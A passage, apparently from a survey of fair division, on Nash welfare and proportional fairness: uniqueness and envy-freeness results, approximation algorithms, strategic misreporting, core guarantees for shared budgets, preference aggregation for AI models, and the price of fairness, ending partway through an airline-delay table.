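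For example, 100 small steps of this kind lead from (4, 1) to about (1.995, 1.995). With more steps, the result approaches (2, 2), so f can't score (2, 2) above (4, 1). Similar steps from (2, 2) towards (4, 1) show that f can't score (4, 1) above (2, 2) either.

A list with a zero must rank below every list without one, because replacing its zeros with small positive numbers never lowers its score and can make its product as small as desired.

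Celine and colleagues proved the same result for a weaker requirement, under which adding at most k goods to anyone's share must bring it up to 1/n of the value they place on all the goods. Earlier proofs covered only k = 1, and the most general of them, by Sheung Man Yuen and Warut Suksompong, relied on goods that differed from one another.

The theorem is so strict because the first step allows each person's values to be on any scale, and a criterion that compares utilities between people will go wrong for some choice of scales. The theorem is therefore closely related to the argument from scale invariance, and someone who rejects that argument because they think the scales are meaningful can also reject the requirement that envy be limited.

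### Criteria that match the product in narrower settings

The theorem leaves room for other criteria when the possible values are restricted. Under harmonic welfare, a person with a utility of u, which must be a whole number, contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/u

to the score. Montanari, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness for Submodular Valuations*, show that maximising this sum guarantees envy-freeness up to one good whenever every value is a whole number. One can prove this by the same method as for the product. If envy remains after removing a good, it must amount to at least one whole unit, so V is at least u + a + 1. That extra unit is enough to make the harmonic gain from moving the good larger than the loss.

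Nash and harmonic welfare differ mainly over people with very little. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, give an example that works for four or more people. With ten people and ten goods, person 1 values only good 1, at 10. Each of the others values only the good with their own number, at 1, and the one before it, at 9. Everyone gets something only if each person takes the good with their own number. Maximising Nash welfare leads to this allocation, which gives person 1 a utility of 10 and everyone else 1. Maximising harmonic welfare leaves person 2 with nothing, which lets persons 3 to 10 have 9 or 10 each. Total utility rises from 19 to 83, nobody else is worse off, and the allocation is still envy-free up to one good. Many people would prefer it unless person 2's single unit is essential.

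Harmonic welfare avoids the extreme treatment of zeros because a person with nothing contributes 0 to the score instead of minus infinity. For large utilities, the harmonic sum is close to log u plus a constant, so the two criteria should usually agree with Spliddit's 1,000 points. But the guarantee depends on the unit of measurement. For example, two people might divide ten identical goods that are worth 0.01 each to the first person and 1 each to the second. If the harmonic formula is extended smoothly to fractions, harmonic welfare gives all ten goods to the second person. Recording the same values as 1 and 100 restores the guarantee.

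Celine, Suksompong and Yuen also consider problems in which each person's values add up to the same total but need not be whole numbers. With three or more people, maximising the product of people's values is still the only rule based on adding up a separate score for each person that guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. With two people, other such rules also guarantee it.

Eckart and colleagues study normalised power means, which divide each person's utility by their value for all the goods and then apply an α-fair criterion. When goods can be split, every α of 1 or more guarantees each person at least 1/n of their value for all the goods, but only α = 1 rules out envy. With whole items and two people, every α of 1 or more guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. With three or more people, this guarantee fails for every α above 1. These results are consistent with the uniqueness theorem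 because the score depends on each person's value for all the goods as well as on the utilities.

For two people, maximising the product may not be the best choice. Eckart and colleagues credit Benjamin Plaut and Tim Roughgarden with proving that, for two people, applying the egalitarian criterion to normalised values always gives an EFX allocation. For Rosa and Sam, this criterion moves the rug to Rosa, so she gets half of her total value and Sam gets 62% of his. That seems better than leaving her with less than a third. The case for the product is stronger in larger groups, where these alternatives lose their guarantees.

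### Finding the allocation

Finding the Nash allocation of whole items is hard even for two people with identical values. The product of their utilities is largest when their totals are as close as possible, so finding this allocation would show whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of problems that appear to have none.

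This matters little for families. Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program that relies on Spliddit's values being whole numbers up to 1,000. It solved problems with 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds, and a problem the size of a real inheritance, with ten siblings and about 1,400 items, in about 15 seconds.

For problems too large to solve exactly, researchers look for fast methods that guarantee a geometric mean of utilities within some factor of the best possible. Early methods guaranteed a factor of 2.89, and later ones lowered this to e (about 2.72) and then 2. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) improved it to e^(1/e), about 1.445.

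Barman and colleagues proved that when everyone has the same values, the highest possible geometric mean of utilities is at most e^(1/e), or about 1.44, times that of any allocation that is envy-free up to one good. The following example approaches this limit. In a large group of people with identical values, a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) each own a house, and everyone has an equal share of many small goods. A house is worth far more than one person's share of the small goods. The division is envy-free up to one good, because removing an owner's house ends the envy. If the owners gave their small goods to the other 37%, they would barely notice the loss, but the utility of the people without houses would be multiplied by e. The geometric mean would rise by a factor of about e^(1/e).

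In July, Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm*, improved the factor for the first time in over eight years. An existing method starts from a division that splits items and then rounds it to whole ones. Viswanathan found that this method loses the full factor only for people whose goods resemble the example above, with a few very valuable goods and many small ones. The new algorithm handles these cases by allocating the valuable goods first and then moving small goods towards those who missed out. It improves the factor by a small, unspecified constant. The factor is still far above the known limits. No fast method can guarantee a factor below 1.069 unless P = NP, or below 1.076 if the unique games conjecture, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such problems, is true.

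With ten people, a factor of 1.445 allows the product of utilities to be about 40 times smaller than the largest possible. One person could then have a fortieth of their utility in the Nash-optimal allocation while the others kept theirs. An allocation within this factor therefore need not be envy-free up to one good or Pareto optimal.

The algorithm by Barman and colleagues guarantees both limited envy and Pareto optimality without finding the largest product. It sets a price for each good and lets people hold only the goods that give them the most value per unit of money. It then moves goods and raises prices until each person's share costs at least as much as any other person's share without its most expensive item. This adapts equal budgets to whole items, and it rules out larger envy for the same reason as before. The algorithm's running time grows with the size of the values, so it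 is fast when they are small.

### Gaining by misreporting

Multiplying all of one's values by the same number never changes a Nash allocation, but changing their proportions can. Suppose Omar reports his true values of 9 for the orchard and 1 for the pasture, while Lena, whose true values are 6 and 4, tries other reports:

| Lena's report (orchard, pasture) | Prices (orchard, pasture) | Lena's true utility | Omar's utility |
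|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4), the truth | 1.2, 0.8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| (8, 2) | 1.6, 0.4 | 6.25 | 5.63 |
| (8.9, 1.1) | 1.78, 0.22 | 6.63 | 5.06 |
| (9.5, 0.5) | 1.8, 0.2 | 3.33 | 5 |

Lena gains by pretending to care little about the pasture. Omar doesn't want it, so its price falls, and she has more money left for the orchard. But if she exaggerates until she seems to care less about it than Omar does, he gets the pasture and she loses a third of her utility. To avoid this, she needs to know roughly what Omar will report.

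Omar is partly protected because he reported his true values. The allocation is envy-free under the reported values, so whatever Lena reports, he never envies her and always gets at least 5, half of his total. Her lies can take away only what he would have had above that.

When goods can be split, nobody can more than double their utility by misreporting under Nash welfare. Bei and colleagues show that this limit also holds when people divide a varied resource like land and can lie about where its valuable parts are. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, study groups that coordinate their lies. In a group of any size, at least one member can't more than double their utility. But if the others are content not to lose anything, one member of a group of c people can multiply their utility by up to c + 1. When people take turns picking whole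 items, one member's gain has no such limit, even in a group of two.

Splitting every good equally removes the incentive to lie, because the reports don't affect the split, but it gives Lena and Omar 5 each instead of 5 and 7.5. Bei and colleagues describe another method in which honesty is always best and everyone gets at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their Nash utility, although some of the goods go to nobody.

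Caragiannis and colleagues cite a theorem by James Schummer that, even with two people and goods that can be split, the only Pareto optimal rules under which nobody can gain by lying are dictatorial. They don't regard manipulation as a major concern on Spliddit, because users submit their values privately and know little about each other's. This reasoning is weaker for siblings, who often know exactly which items the others want.

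The conflict disappears when each person either wants an item or doesn't, so that every value is 1 or 0. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that, with suitable tie-breaking, no group can then misreport to the benefit of all its members. The allocation is also Pareto optimal, envy-free up to one good and quick to compute.

In this setting, Pareto optimality means that every wanted item goes to somebody who wants it, so total utility is the same in every Pareto-optimal allocation. What remains is how evenly to spread it, and the product and the egalitarian criterion give the same answer. For example, if one person has five wanted items and another has three, moving an item that both want from the first to the second raises the product from 15 to 16 and the lowest utility from three to four. People also have no proportions between values to distort.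 They can hide an interest in an item and give up their claim to it, or pretend to want one and risk receiving it in place of something useful.

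## Shared decisions: giving groups influence in proportion to their size

People who share an office all hear the same radio, unlike siblings who divide an inheritance and each take home something different. Nobody in the office can envy another person's share of the radio, but they may disagree about what it should play. The same is true of a town's parks, a club's meeting times and a lottery over candidates.

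Suppose ten people share a radio. Six like only the jazz station, three like only the folk station, and one likes only the classical station. They can divide the day between the stations in any proportions, and each person's utility is the fraction of the day when their station is on. If the fractions are a, b and c, the sum of log utilities is

6 log a + 3 log b + log c

A little extra time d for jazz raises this by 6d/a. The same time would add 3d/b for folk or d/c for classical. As with a single private resource, these amounts must be equal at the best division, so the stations get time in proportion to their audiences, which means 60%, 30% and 10%.

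Under the alpha-fair criterion, each station's time is proportional to its audience raised to the power 1/α:

| Criterion | Jazz (6 people) | Folk (3 people) | Classical (1 person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (α = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| α = 1/2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Egalitarian (limit as α → ∞) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When six jazz fans and one classical fan must listen to the same music, a utilitarian plays jazz all day because an hour of it pleases the most people. The egalitarian criterion gives jazz and classical equal time.

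Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, credit Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong with proving that, among rules that maximise the sum of a score f(u) for each person, only the logarithm always gives like-minded groups at least their proportional share. The radio example shows why. If groups that make up fractions s and t of the population get fractions s and t of the time, maximising the total score requires s × f′(s) = t × f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. This must hold for groups of every size, so f′(s) must be proportional to 1/s, as it is for the logarithm.

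### The core

A group's fair share is less obvious when tastes overlap, as they usually do. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) borrowed an answer from game theory in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, which studies cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. A division is in the core if no group of s people, out of n, could take a fraction s/n of the resource and use it to make all its members better off. For a group of one, this is the 1/n guarantee, and for the whole population it means that no alternative is better for everybody.

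The core contains only one division of the radio's day, because each audience can claim its proportional share and the three shares add up to the whole day.

If utility is proportional to the time or money spent, the proportionally fair allocation is always in the core. Suppose it gives person i utility xᵢ, and some group of s of the n people could all do better by using s/n of the resource on their own. Let yᵢ be person i's utility if the whole resource were used the way this group would use its share. The share alone gives each member (s/n) × yᵢ, which is more than xᵢ. So yᵢ/xᵢ is greater than n/s for each of the s members, and these ratios add up to more than n. But proportional fairness requires the ratios for all n people to add up to at most n, so no such group can exist.

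The core protects groups whose members only partly agree. Suppose one listener likes jazz, one likes jazz and folk, one likes folk and one likes news. If jazz and folk each get 35% of the day and news gets 30%, everyone hears something they like for more than a quarter of the day. But the three music lovers could use their 75% of the day to give jazz and folk 37.5% each, and all three would do better. The Nash division does this and leaves 25% for news.

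Aziz and colleagues prove another guarantee, which they call average fair share. If s people have an option they all like, their average utility must be at least s/n. This also follows from the ratio test. Choosing the common option all the time would give each of them a utility of 1, so the reciprocals of their actual utilities add up to at most n, and their average reciprocal is at most n/s. The average of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of their average reciprocal, so the average utility is at least s/n.

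A simpler way to respect everyone's share would be to let each of n people spend 1/n of the budget alone, but this can miss compromises that everyone prefers. In an example from Fain and colleagues, half the voters value one project at 0.6, the other half value a second project at 0.6, and everyone values a third at 0.4. If people spend separately, the first two projects each get half the budget and everyone gets 0.3. Maximizing Nash welfare puts the whole budget into the third project and gives everyone 0.4.

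The core result may not hold when extra money brings diminishing returns. Suppose two people share a budget of $100 and each cares about a different project. The first person's utility is the square root of the spending on their project, and the second's is the spending itself. Nash welfare divides the money in proportion to the elasticities of these utilities, 1/2 and 1, so the first project gets about $33 and the second $67. The first person would do better by spending their $50 share on their own project, so this division is not in the core. Fain and colleagues replaced the sum of logs with a related formula that gives a core allocation for many utilities of this kind.

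When utilities are concave, the Nash choice does stay in the core if a group's share is a probability of deciding how to spend the whole budget, instead of a sum of money (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026, *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*). In the example, an even chance of spending all $100 gives the first person an expected utility of 5, compared with 5.8 under the Nash division.

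When the options cannot be divided, as with seats on a committee, it is hard to prove even that a core outcome exists. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) uses a fractional Nash allocation to prove that one exists whenever there are at most eight voters.

### Funding projects from voluntary contributions

Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to one organisation of their choice. In 2017 more than 10 million of them directed over 300 million euros this way. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, point out that many would probably be happy with any of several organisations, and that if taxpayers could list all of these, the money could be divided in a way everyone prefers to the current one. The utilitarian rule would give all the money to the most popular organisation, and people who dislike that organisation would stop taking part.

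Brandl and colleagues propose maximizing Nash welfare, with each person weighted by their contribution. Suppose Mina and Nils each pay $100 into a street fund for trees and snow clearing. Mina values only the trees, at 1 per dollar. Nils values trees at 1 per dollar and snow clearing at 3. The utilitarian rule would spend all $200 on snow clearing. Maximizing Nash welfare puts $150 into trees and $50 into snow clearing, giving Mina a utility of 150 and Nils 300.

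This division never uses people's money for projects they don't want. Half of Nils's utility comes from each project, so we can count half of his $100 as going to each, while all of Mina's goes to trees. Brandl and colleagues prove that each person's money can always be split this way, in proportion to the utility they get from each project.

The breakdown also gives everyone personal prices. Mina pays 67 cents of each dollar spent on trees and nothing towards snow clearing, while Nils pays the other 33 cents for trees and the full dollar for snow clearing. At these prices, they agree on the division they have, because neither could do better with $100. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, and Fain and colleagues proved that maximising Nash welfare produces one whenever doubling all the spending would double everyone's utility. In a market for private goods, by contrast, people face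 the same prices and buy different shares.

People can reach the division without a central calculation. In every round, each person splits their contribution among the projects in proportion to the utility they got from each one in the previous round. If Mina and Nils start with $100 for each project, the amount for trees rises to $125, then $136, then $141, and approaches $150.

Brandl and colleagues' main theorem is that the Nash rule gives people an incentive to contribute, because if someone pays in an extra dollar, spending on the projects that person finds acceptable rises by at least a dollar. The researchers know of no other Pareto optimal rule that guarantees this increase however many projects there are.

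The guarantee is limited because it does not distinguish between acceptable projects and favourite ones. If Nils kept his $100 out of the fund, Mina's money would go to trees, and he could spend his own on snow clearing, which would raise his utility from 300 to 400.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no Pareto optimal rule can always remove this temptation to stay out of the pool. Suppose three neighbours have $100 each. A shared garden is worth 1 per dollar to all of them, and each also has a private favourite worth 1.8 per dollar to them and nothing to the others. If they all put their money into the garden, each gets 300. But a neighbour who stays out while the others put $200 into the garden gets 200 from the garden and 180 from their favourite, for a total of 380. If all three stay out, each gets only 180. The problem disappears when people either approve or disapprove of each project,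 since each person then values all their approved projects equally. It also matters less where people can't fund projects on their own.

### Hiding what one likes

People can gain by pretending not to like an option that others will support anyway. Suppose seven people share a radio. Two like only jazz, three like jazz and folk, Quinn likes folk and classical, and one likes only classical. Maximizing Nash welfare gives jazz 66.7% of the day, folk 8.3% and classical 25%, so Quinn has a utility of 33.3%. If Quinn claims to like only folk, the shares become 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%. Quinn still enjoys the classical music, so Quinn's utility rises to 42.9%.

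Having many participants doesn't always reduce the gain from lying. In an example from Fain and colleagues, one person values the first of two projects twice as much as the second, another values the second twice as much as the first, and everyone else is indifferent. If everyone votes honestly, the budget is split equally. If either of the two claims to care only about their favourite, that project gets the whole budget and the liar's utility rises by a third, however many indifferent people there are. The liar needs to know how the others will vote.

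Brandt reports in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* that, with at least four options and six voters, no rule can at once be Pareto optimal, prevent voters from gaining by lying, and always give everyone a utility above zero.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that, as with private goods that can be split, a lie under Nash welfare can never more than double the liar's utility. The proof applies the ratio test twice:

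1. Compare the result after the lie with the result if the liar had stayed away. By the test, the other n − 1 people's ratios, from the first result to the second, add up to at most n. Their product is therefore at most (n/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than e.

2. The result without the liar has the largest possible product for the others. Their product after the lie is therefore more than 1/e of what it would have been under honest voting.

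3. Now compare the honest result with the result after the lie. The others' n − 1 ratios have a product of more than 1/e, so they must add up to more than n − 2. By the test, all n ratios add up to at most n, which leaves less than 2 for the liar.

They also prove that no rule that satisfies average fair share can have a lower limit than 2. For the egalitarian rule, the largest possible gain grows with the number of options. In every simulation with 100 voters and 10 options, some voter could gain by lying under Nash welfare, but the best gain averaged 11% to 18%, compared with about 74% under the egalitarian rule. Voters who don't know how others will vote would gain less, so the incentive to lie seems a tolerable weakness.

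### When another rule may be better

The egalitarian rule suits services that everyone must be able to use. If a club must train its members in safety, someone who can only attend on Sundays needs a session as much as the fifty who can come on Mondays. Aziz and colleagues also prove that nobody can gain by lying under this rule if the organisers can exclude people from options they claim to dislike. Nash welfare lacks this property, although the violation they found by computer is tiny. In a group of 36, a person who falsely claims to like an extra option raises their utility from 41.6% to 41.8%.

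The utilitarian rule is simple, and voters never gain by lying when they only approve or disapprove of options. It can also be less harsh on minorities than the radio example suggests. Fain and colleagues examined votes from real participatory budgeting elections and found that the utilitarian choices matched the core outcomes they computed. A likely reason is that each project had a fixed cost, so a popular project used only part of the budget and the rest went to projects that other people liked. If two blocs disagreed about everything, a majority of one vote would still decide the whole budget.

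The conditional utilitarian rule is a compromise that allocates 1/n of the resource on behalf of each of the n people, giving it to whichever of that person's approved options has the most support. Like-minded groups get a share proportional to their size, and no one can gain by lying about which options they approve. The rule can waste resources, but for small groups the loss is usually low, which makes it a serious alternative to Nash welfare when people are likely to vote strategically.

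The rule can be wasteful, depending on how people's tastes overlap. In a five-person example from Aziz and colleagues, three people like jazz and the other two like folk. One jazz fan and one folk fan also like news, and another jazz fan and the other folk fan also like sport. The rule gives jazz 60% of the day, folk 20%, and news and sport 10% each. Giving jazz 70% and folk 30% would leave four people as well off as before, and the person who likes only jazz would get it for 70% of the day instead of 60%.

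### Extra voters, split groups and very small minorities

A rule that gives larger groups more influence also gives people a reason to register fake participants. Under Nash welfare, if the classical fan in the ten-person office registers an invented listener with the same taste, classical music's share rises from 10% to 18%. Under the egalitarian rule, adding a voter with the same taste as an existing one doesn't change the result, so fake voters like this have no effect, but a second real classical fan would have no reason to vote. Under Nash welfare, taking part always helps a voter who isn't already fully satisfied.

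Splitting a group, unlike enlarging it, doesn't raise its total share under Nash welfare. Suppose the six jazz fans divide into three who like only bebop and three who like only swing. Nash welfare gives each half 30%, the same total as before, and the other listeners' shares don't change. The egalitarian rule rewards the split, because it now has four groups and gives each a quarter of the day, raising jazz from a third to a half. Fake identities don't help under Nash welfare either when money determines the weights. Brandl and colleagues note that replacing one donor with two who have the same tastes and the same total contribution changes nothing.

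The complaint about very small minorities is harder to answer. One person in a thousand gets 0.1% of the day, or about 86 seconds, which is useless to someone who wants to hear a symphony. Caring far more than the others doesn't increase that person's share, because rescaling anyone's utility leaves the Nash welfare allocation unchanged. The egalitarian rule would give this person half the day if the other 999 agreed with each other, which is hard to justify when people are sharing a radio.

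The zero point of utility can be set at a minimum level of service, like a subsistence level. If a station is worthless until it has 5% of the day, measuring utility from that 5% gives the lone listener 5.09%. But twenty groups that each needed 5% would use up the whole day.

### One AI model for many users

Developers usually train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, in an idealised case, the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. They compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to make that judgement, because indifferent users produce the same data as users split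 evenly between strong opposing views. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of tastes, which is enough to approximate Nash welfare. They assume that each user's utility is a linear function of the model's numerical representation of an answer, and Nash welfare also requires those utilities to be positive.

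A model can also share its behaviour between users, as the office shares its radio. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a single model can have the same expected effect on people's welfare as following a randomly chosen person each time, which would give the office groups shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The paper compares ways of combining preferences using real judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies systems that choose repeatedly on behalf of several people, and defines a core in terms of their shares of decision-making power. Maximising the product of these shares gives an outcome in the core, but maximising the product of people's rewards may not. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting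 methods, including approval voting, to choose one policy for people with different goals.

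## How much total utility fairness costs

The price of fairness is the fraction of the largest possible total utility that people give up by choosing a fair allocation. When Lena and Omar divided an orchard and a pasture, the utilitarian division gave them a total of 13, Nash welfare gave 12.5 and the egalitarian criterion gave 12. The price was 3.8% for Nash welfare and 7.7% for the egalitarian criterion. In other problems, a fair allocation can lose almost all of the largest possible total.

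Bertsimas and colleagues introduced this measure in 2011 and calculated how high it can go, assuming that the utility set is convex and compact. In the simplest version, they also assumed that everyone has the same maximum utility, which is the most a person could get if the allocation were chosen only to benefit them.

Their egalitarian criterion compares what fraction of their own maximum each person gets, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. It matches the ordinary egalitarian criterion when the maximums are equal, but not always when they differ. In the workshop, for example, the ordinary criterion gave Cara and Dev 2 items each, while the fraction-based one gives them 3 and 1.5.

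With n people and equal maximums, the price of proportional fairness is at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n

and the price of the egalitarian criterion is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| People | Proportional fairness | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

In a large group, the best total can therefore be about √n/2 times the proportionally fair total and about n/4 times the egalitarian one.

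### Four people and one machine

Suppose four people share a machine for a day, and none of them can get a utility above 1 from it. Two of them are fast and reach 1 after half a day. The other two need the whole day. The feasible utilities satisfy

u₁/2 + u₂/2 + u₃ + u₄ ≤ 1

The utilitarian criterion gives the fast people all the time, while proportional fairness gives everyone a quarter of a day. In a variant of the problem, the fast people need only a quarter of a day each to reach 1:

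| Criterion | Fast people need half a day | Total | Fast people need a quarter of a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Proportional fairness | (0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.5 | (1, 1, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian | 0.33 each | 1.33 | 0.4 each | 1.6 |

In the original problem, proportional fairness loses 25% of the total, the most it can lose with four people. In the variant it loses nothing, because the fast people can use only a quarter of a day. The egalitarian criterion loses 33% in the original and 36% in the variant, the most it can lose with four people. Proportional fairness therefore loses much of the total when some people are much more productive than others and could also use far more than an equal share.

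Such cases arise in ordinary networks. If each of two links carries its own short flow, and two long flows cross both links, the utilitarian and proportionally fair rates are the same as in the original machine problem.

### Why the loss has a limit

Cao and colleagues give a short proof of the limit for proportional fairness. Let x be the proportionally fair allocation, and let everyone's maximum utility be 1. Write cᵢ for 1/(nxᵢ). By the ratio form of the percentage test, every feasible list u satisfies

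c₁u₁ + … + cₙuₙ ≤ 1

We can read cᵢ as the cost of a unit of utility for person i, and 1 as the budget.

1. Enlarge the utility set to include every list that meets this budget and gives nobody more than 1. The allocation x still passes the test, so it is still proportionally fair. The best total can only rise, so the price of fairness can only rise too. It is therefore enough to study sets of this shape.

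2. Finding the best total is now a knapsack problem, like packing a bag with the most valuable items per kilogram. Raise the person with the lowest cost to a utility of 1, then the person with the next lowest, and so on until the budget runs out. Let yᵢ be the resulting utilities and S their total. This uses up the whole budget, so the products cᵢyᵢ add up to 1.

3. The proportionally fair total is the sum of the terms 1/cᵢ, divided by n. Split each term into yᵢ/cᵢ and (1 − yᵢ)/cᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of yᵢ/cᵢ times the sum of cᵢyᵢ is at least S², so the terms yᵢ/cᵢ add up to at least S². Each person could reach 1 alone, so no cᵢ is above 1, and the terms (1 − yᵢ)/cᵢ add up to at least n − S.

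4. The proportionally fair total is therefore at least (S² + n − S)/n. As a fraction of the best total S, this is

(S + n/S − 1)/n

which is smallest when S = √n, where it equals (2√n − 1)/n.

A similar argument works for the egalitarian criterion. If z is the highest utility that everyone can have at once, some list of costs adds up to 1/z and makes every feasible list cost at most 1. Again no cost is above 1. Raising everyone from the utilitarian allocation to a utility of 1 would cost at most n − S more, so the costs add up to at most n + 1 − S. The egalitarian total is at least nz, so the fraction it keeps is at least

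n/(S(n + 1 − S))

This is smallest when S = (n + 1)/2.

If a planner knows the best total S, these formulas are more informative than the worst case. With 100 people, proportional fairness might keep only 19% of the total if S is 10, but it keeps at least 51% if S is 50 and 90% if S is 90. The loss is zero if S is 1, when nobody is more productive than anyone else, and if S is 100, when everyone can have their maximum. Egalitarian allocation might keep only 4% if S is 50.

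The 2011 limit for proportional fairness is exact only when √n is a whole number. Otherwise, a best total of √n would leave somebody partly served, and the proof would require that person's cost to be both 1/√n and 1, which is impossible. Cao and colleagues found the exact limit for every n. For three or more people, it comes from the same formula with S restricted to whole numbers. The correction is small, lowering the limit from 35.0% to 33.3% for six people.

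For two people, proportional fairness loses at most 6.7% of the maximum total utility, instead of 8.6%. The worst case occurs when 0.732u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and neither utility can exceed 1. The utilitarian choice is then (1, 0.268), with a total of 1.268, and the proportionally fair choice is (0.683, 0.5), with a total of 1.183. The limit for the egalitarian criterion is 11.1%.

### When some people could gain much more

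The loss can be larger when people have different maximums. In the workshop, the total falls from 6 items under the utilitarian allocation to 4.5 under the proportionally fair one, a loss of 25%. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, this is the largest possible loss for two people when one person's maximum is twice the other's.

If people's maximum utilities can differ by any amount, the share of total utility lost under proportional fairness can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two people and 90% for ten. It can't exceed this, because everyone gets at least 1/n of their maximum. The loss is close to this limit when one person could gain far more than everyone else. Suppose ten people share a machine, and a full day on it is worth 1,000 to one of them and 1 to each of the others. Proportional fairness gives everyone a tenth of the day, for a total of 100.9 out of a possible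 1,000.

Cao and colleagues prove the same limit of 1 − 1/n for the egalitarian criterion based on fractions of the maximum. The ordinary egalitarian criterion has no such limit. In the example with ten people, it gives everyone a utility of about 0.11 and loses 99.9% of the possible total.

Including a person who can barely benefit can also increase the loss of total utility. With eight people who have equal maximum utilities, proportional fairness loses at most 41.7% of the highest possible total. If a ninth person joins whose maximum is close to zero, the limit rises to 48.1%, because that person can claim a ninth of the resource and produce almost no utility with it.

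One way to avoid the problem is to rescale everyone's utilities so that the maximums are equal. Cao and colleagues accept this when utilities only represent a person's preferences, since rescaling doesn't change those. They reject it for years of life, minutes of delay and money, where the sizes of the numbers mean something. For example, rescaling one patient's two years of life to match another's twenty would hide the eighteen-year difference between them.

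### What the worst-off person loses

Bertsimas and colleagues use the "price of efficiency" to measure how much the worst-off person loses when the rule is not egalitarian. It is the fraction by which the lowest utility falls short of the highest minimum the planner could have guaranteed. They rejected the Gini coefficient and similar indices as measures of unfairness because another Pareto optimal allocation can sometimes score as fairer on these indices than the egalitarian one.

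In a 2012 paper, they worked out both prices for the whole alpha-fair family, again with equal maximums. In the worst cases for total utility, a number x of the n people are fast and each need 1/x of the resource to reach their maximum, while the others need all of it. The fraction of the best total that survives is at least the smallest value, for x between 1 and n, of

(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x)

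At α = 1 this simplifies to the formula for proportional fairness, with x in place of S. As α grows, it approaches the formula for egalitarian allocation. The bound is nearly exact. In the examples that Bertsimas and colleagues constructed, the loss was on average half a percentage point below the bound, and never more than 2.3 points below it.

Proportional fairness hurts the worst-off person most when one slow person shares with many fast ones. Suppose three people each need a quarter of a day on the machine to reach their maximum utility of 1, and a fourth needs the whole day. Proportional fairness gives everyone a quarter of a day, so the utilities are (1, 1, 1, 0.25). The total is as high as possible, but the slow person gets 56% less than the 0.57 that everyone would get under an egalitarian allocation. For n people, the worst-off person can lose at most a fraction (1 − 1/n)² of the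 egalitarian utility.

The formulas give these limits for four people:

| α | Largest loss of total utility | Largest loss to the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| Limit as α → ∞ (egalitarian) | 36% | 0% |

A planner willing to risk a fifth of the total could choose an α of about 0.6, while one who wants the worst-off person to lose at most a fifth would need an α slightly above 3. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest α = 2 for a planner who wants to balance the two losses. They argue that with four people, any α above 2 is hardly worth considering, because moving from there to the egalitarian criterion reduces the total only a little more.

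Judged this way, proportional fairness is closer to the utilitarian end than its reputation as a middle point suggests. The imbalance grows with the number of people, n. For large n, the guaranteed share of the best total shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), and the guaranteed share of the best minimum in proportion to n^(−1/α). At α = 1, which is proportional fairness, these are 1/√n and 1/n. With 100 people, proportional fairness can lose 81% of the total, and it can leave the worst-off person with 98% less than an egalitarian allocation would. Whether that makes α = 1 too low depends on whether losing a percentage of the total matters as much as losing the same percentage of the lowest utility, which the bounds don't show.

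### Four airlines in bad weather

When bad weather reduces airport capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which flights to delay. At the time of a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, the agency rationed landing and take-off slots according to the original schedule. Researchers had proposed plans that would cut total delay by close to 10%, but the agency had adopted none of them. Bertsimas and colleagues say one of the main reasons was that the plans did not address how airlines would share the gains.

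They tested the alpha-fair criteria on two days of severe weather, using about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports. Each airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing rule, and a minute in the air counted as one and a half minutes on the ground. The four airlines had almost identical maximums. These are the results for May 13, 2005, in minutes saved:

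| | Utilitarian | α = 1/2 | Proportional fairness | α = 2 | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 0 | 802.5 | 892.5 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 990 | 862.5 | 922.5 | 945 | 967.5 |
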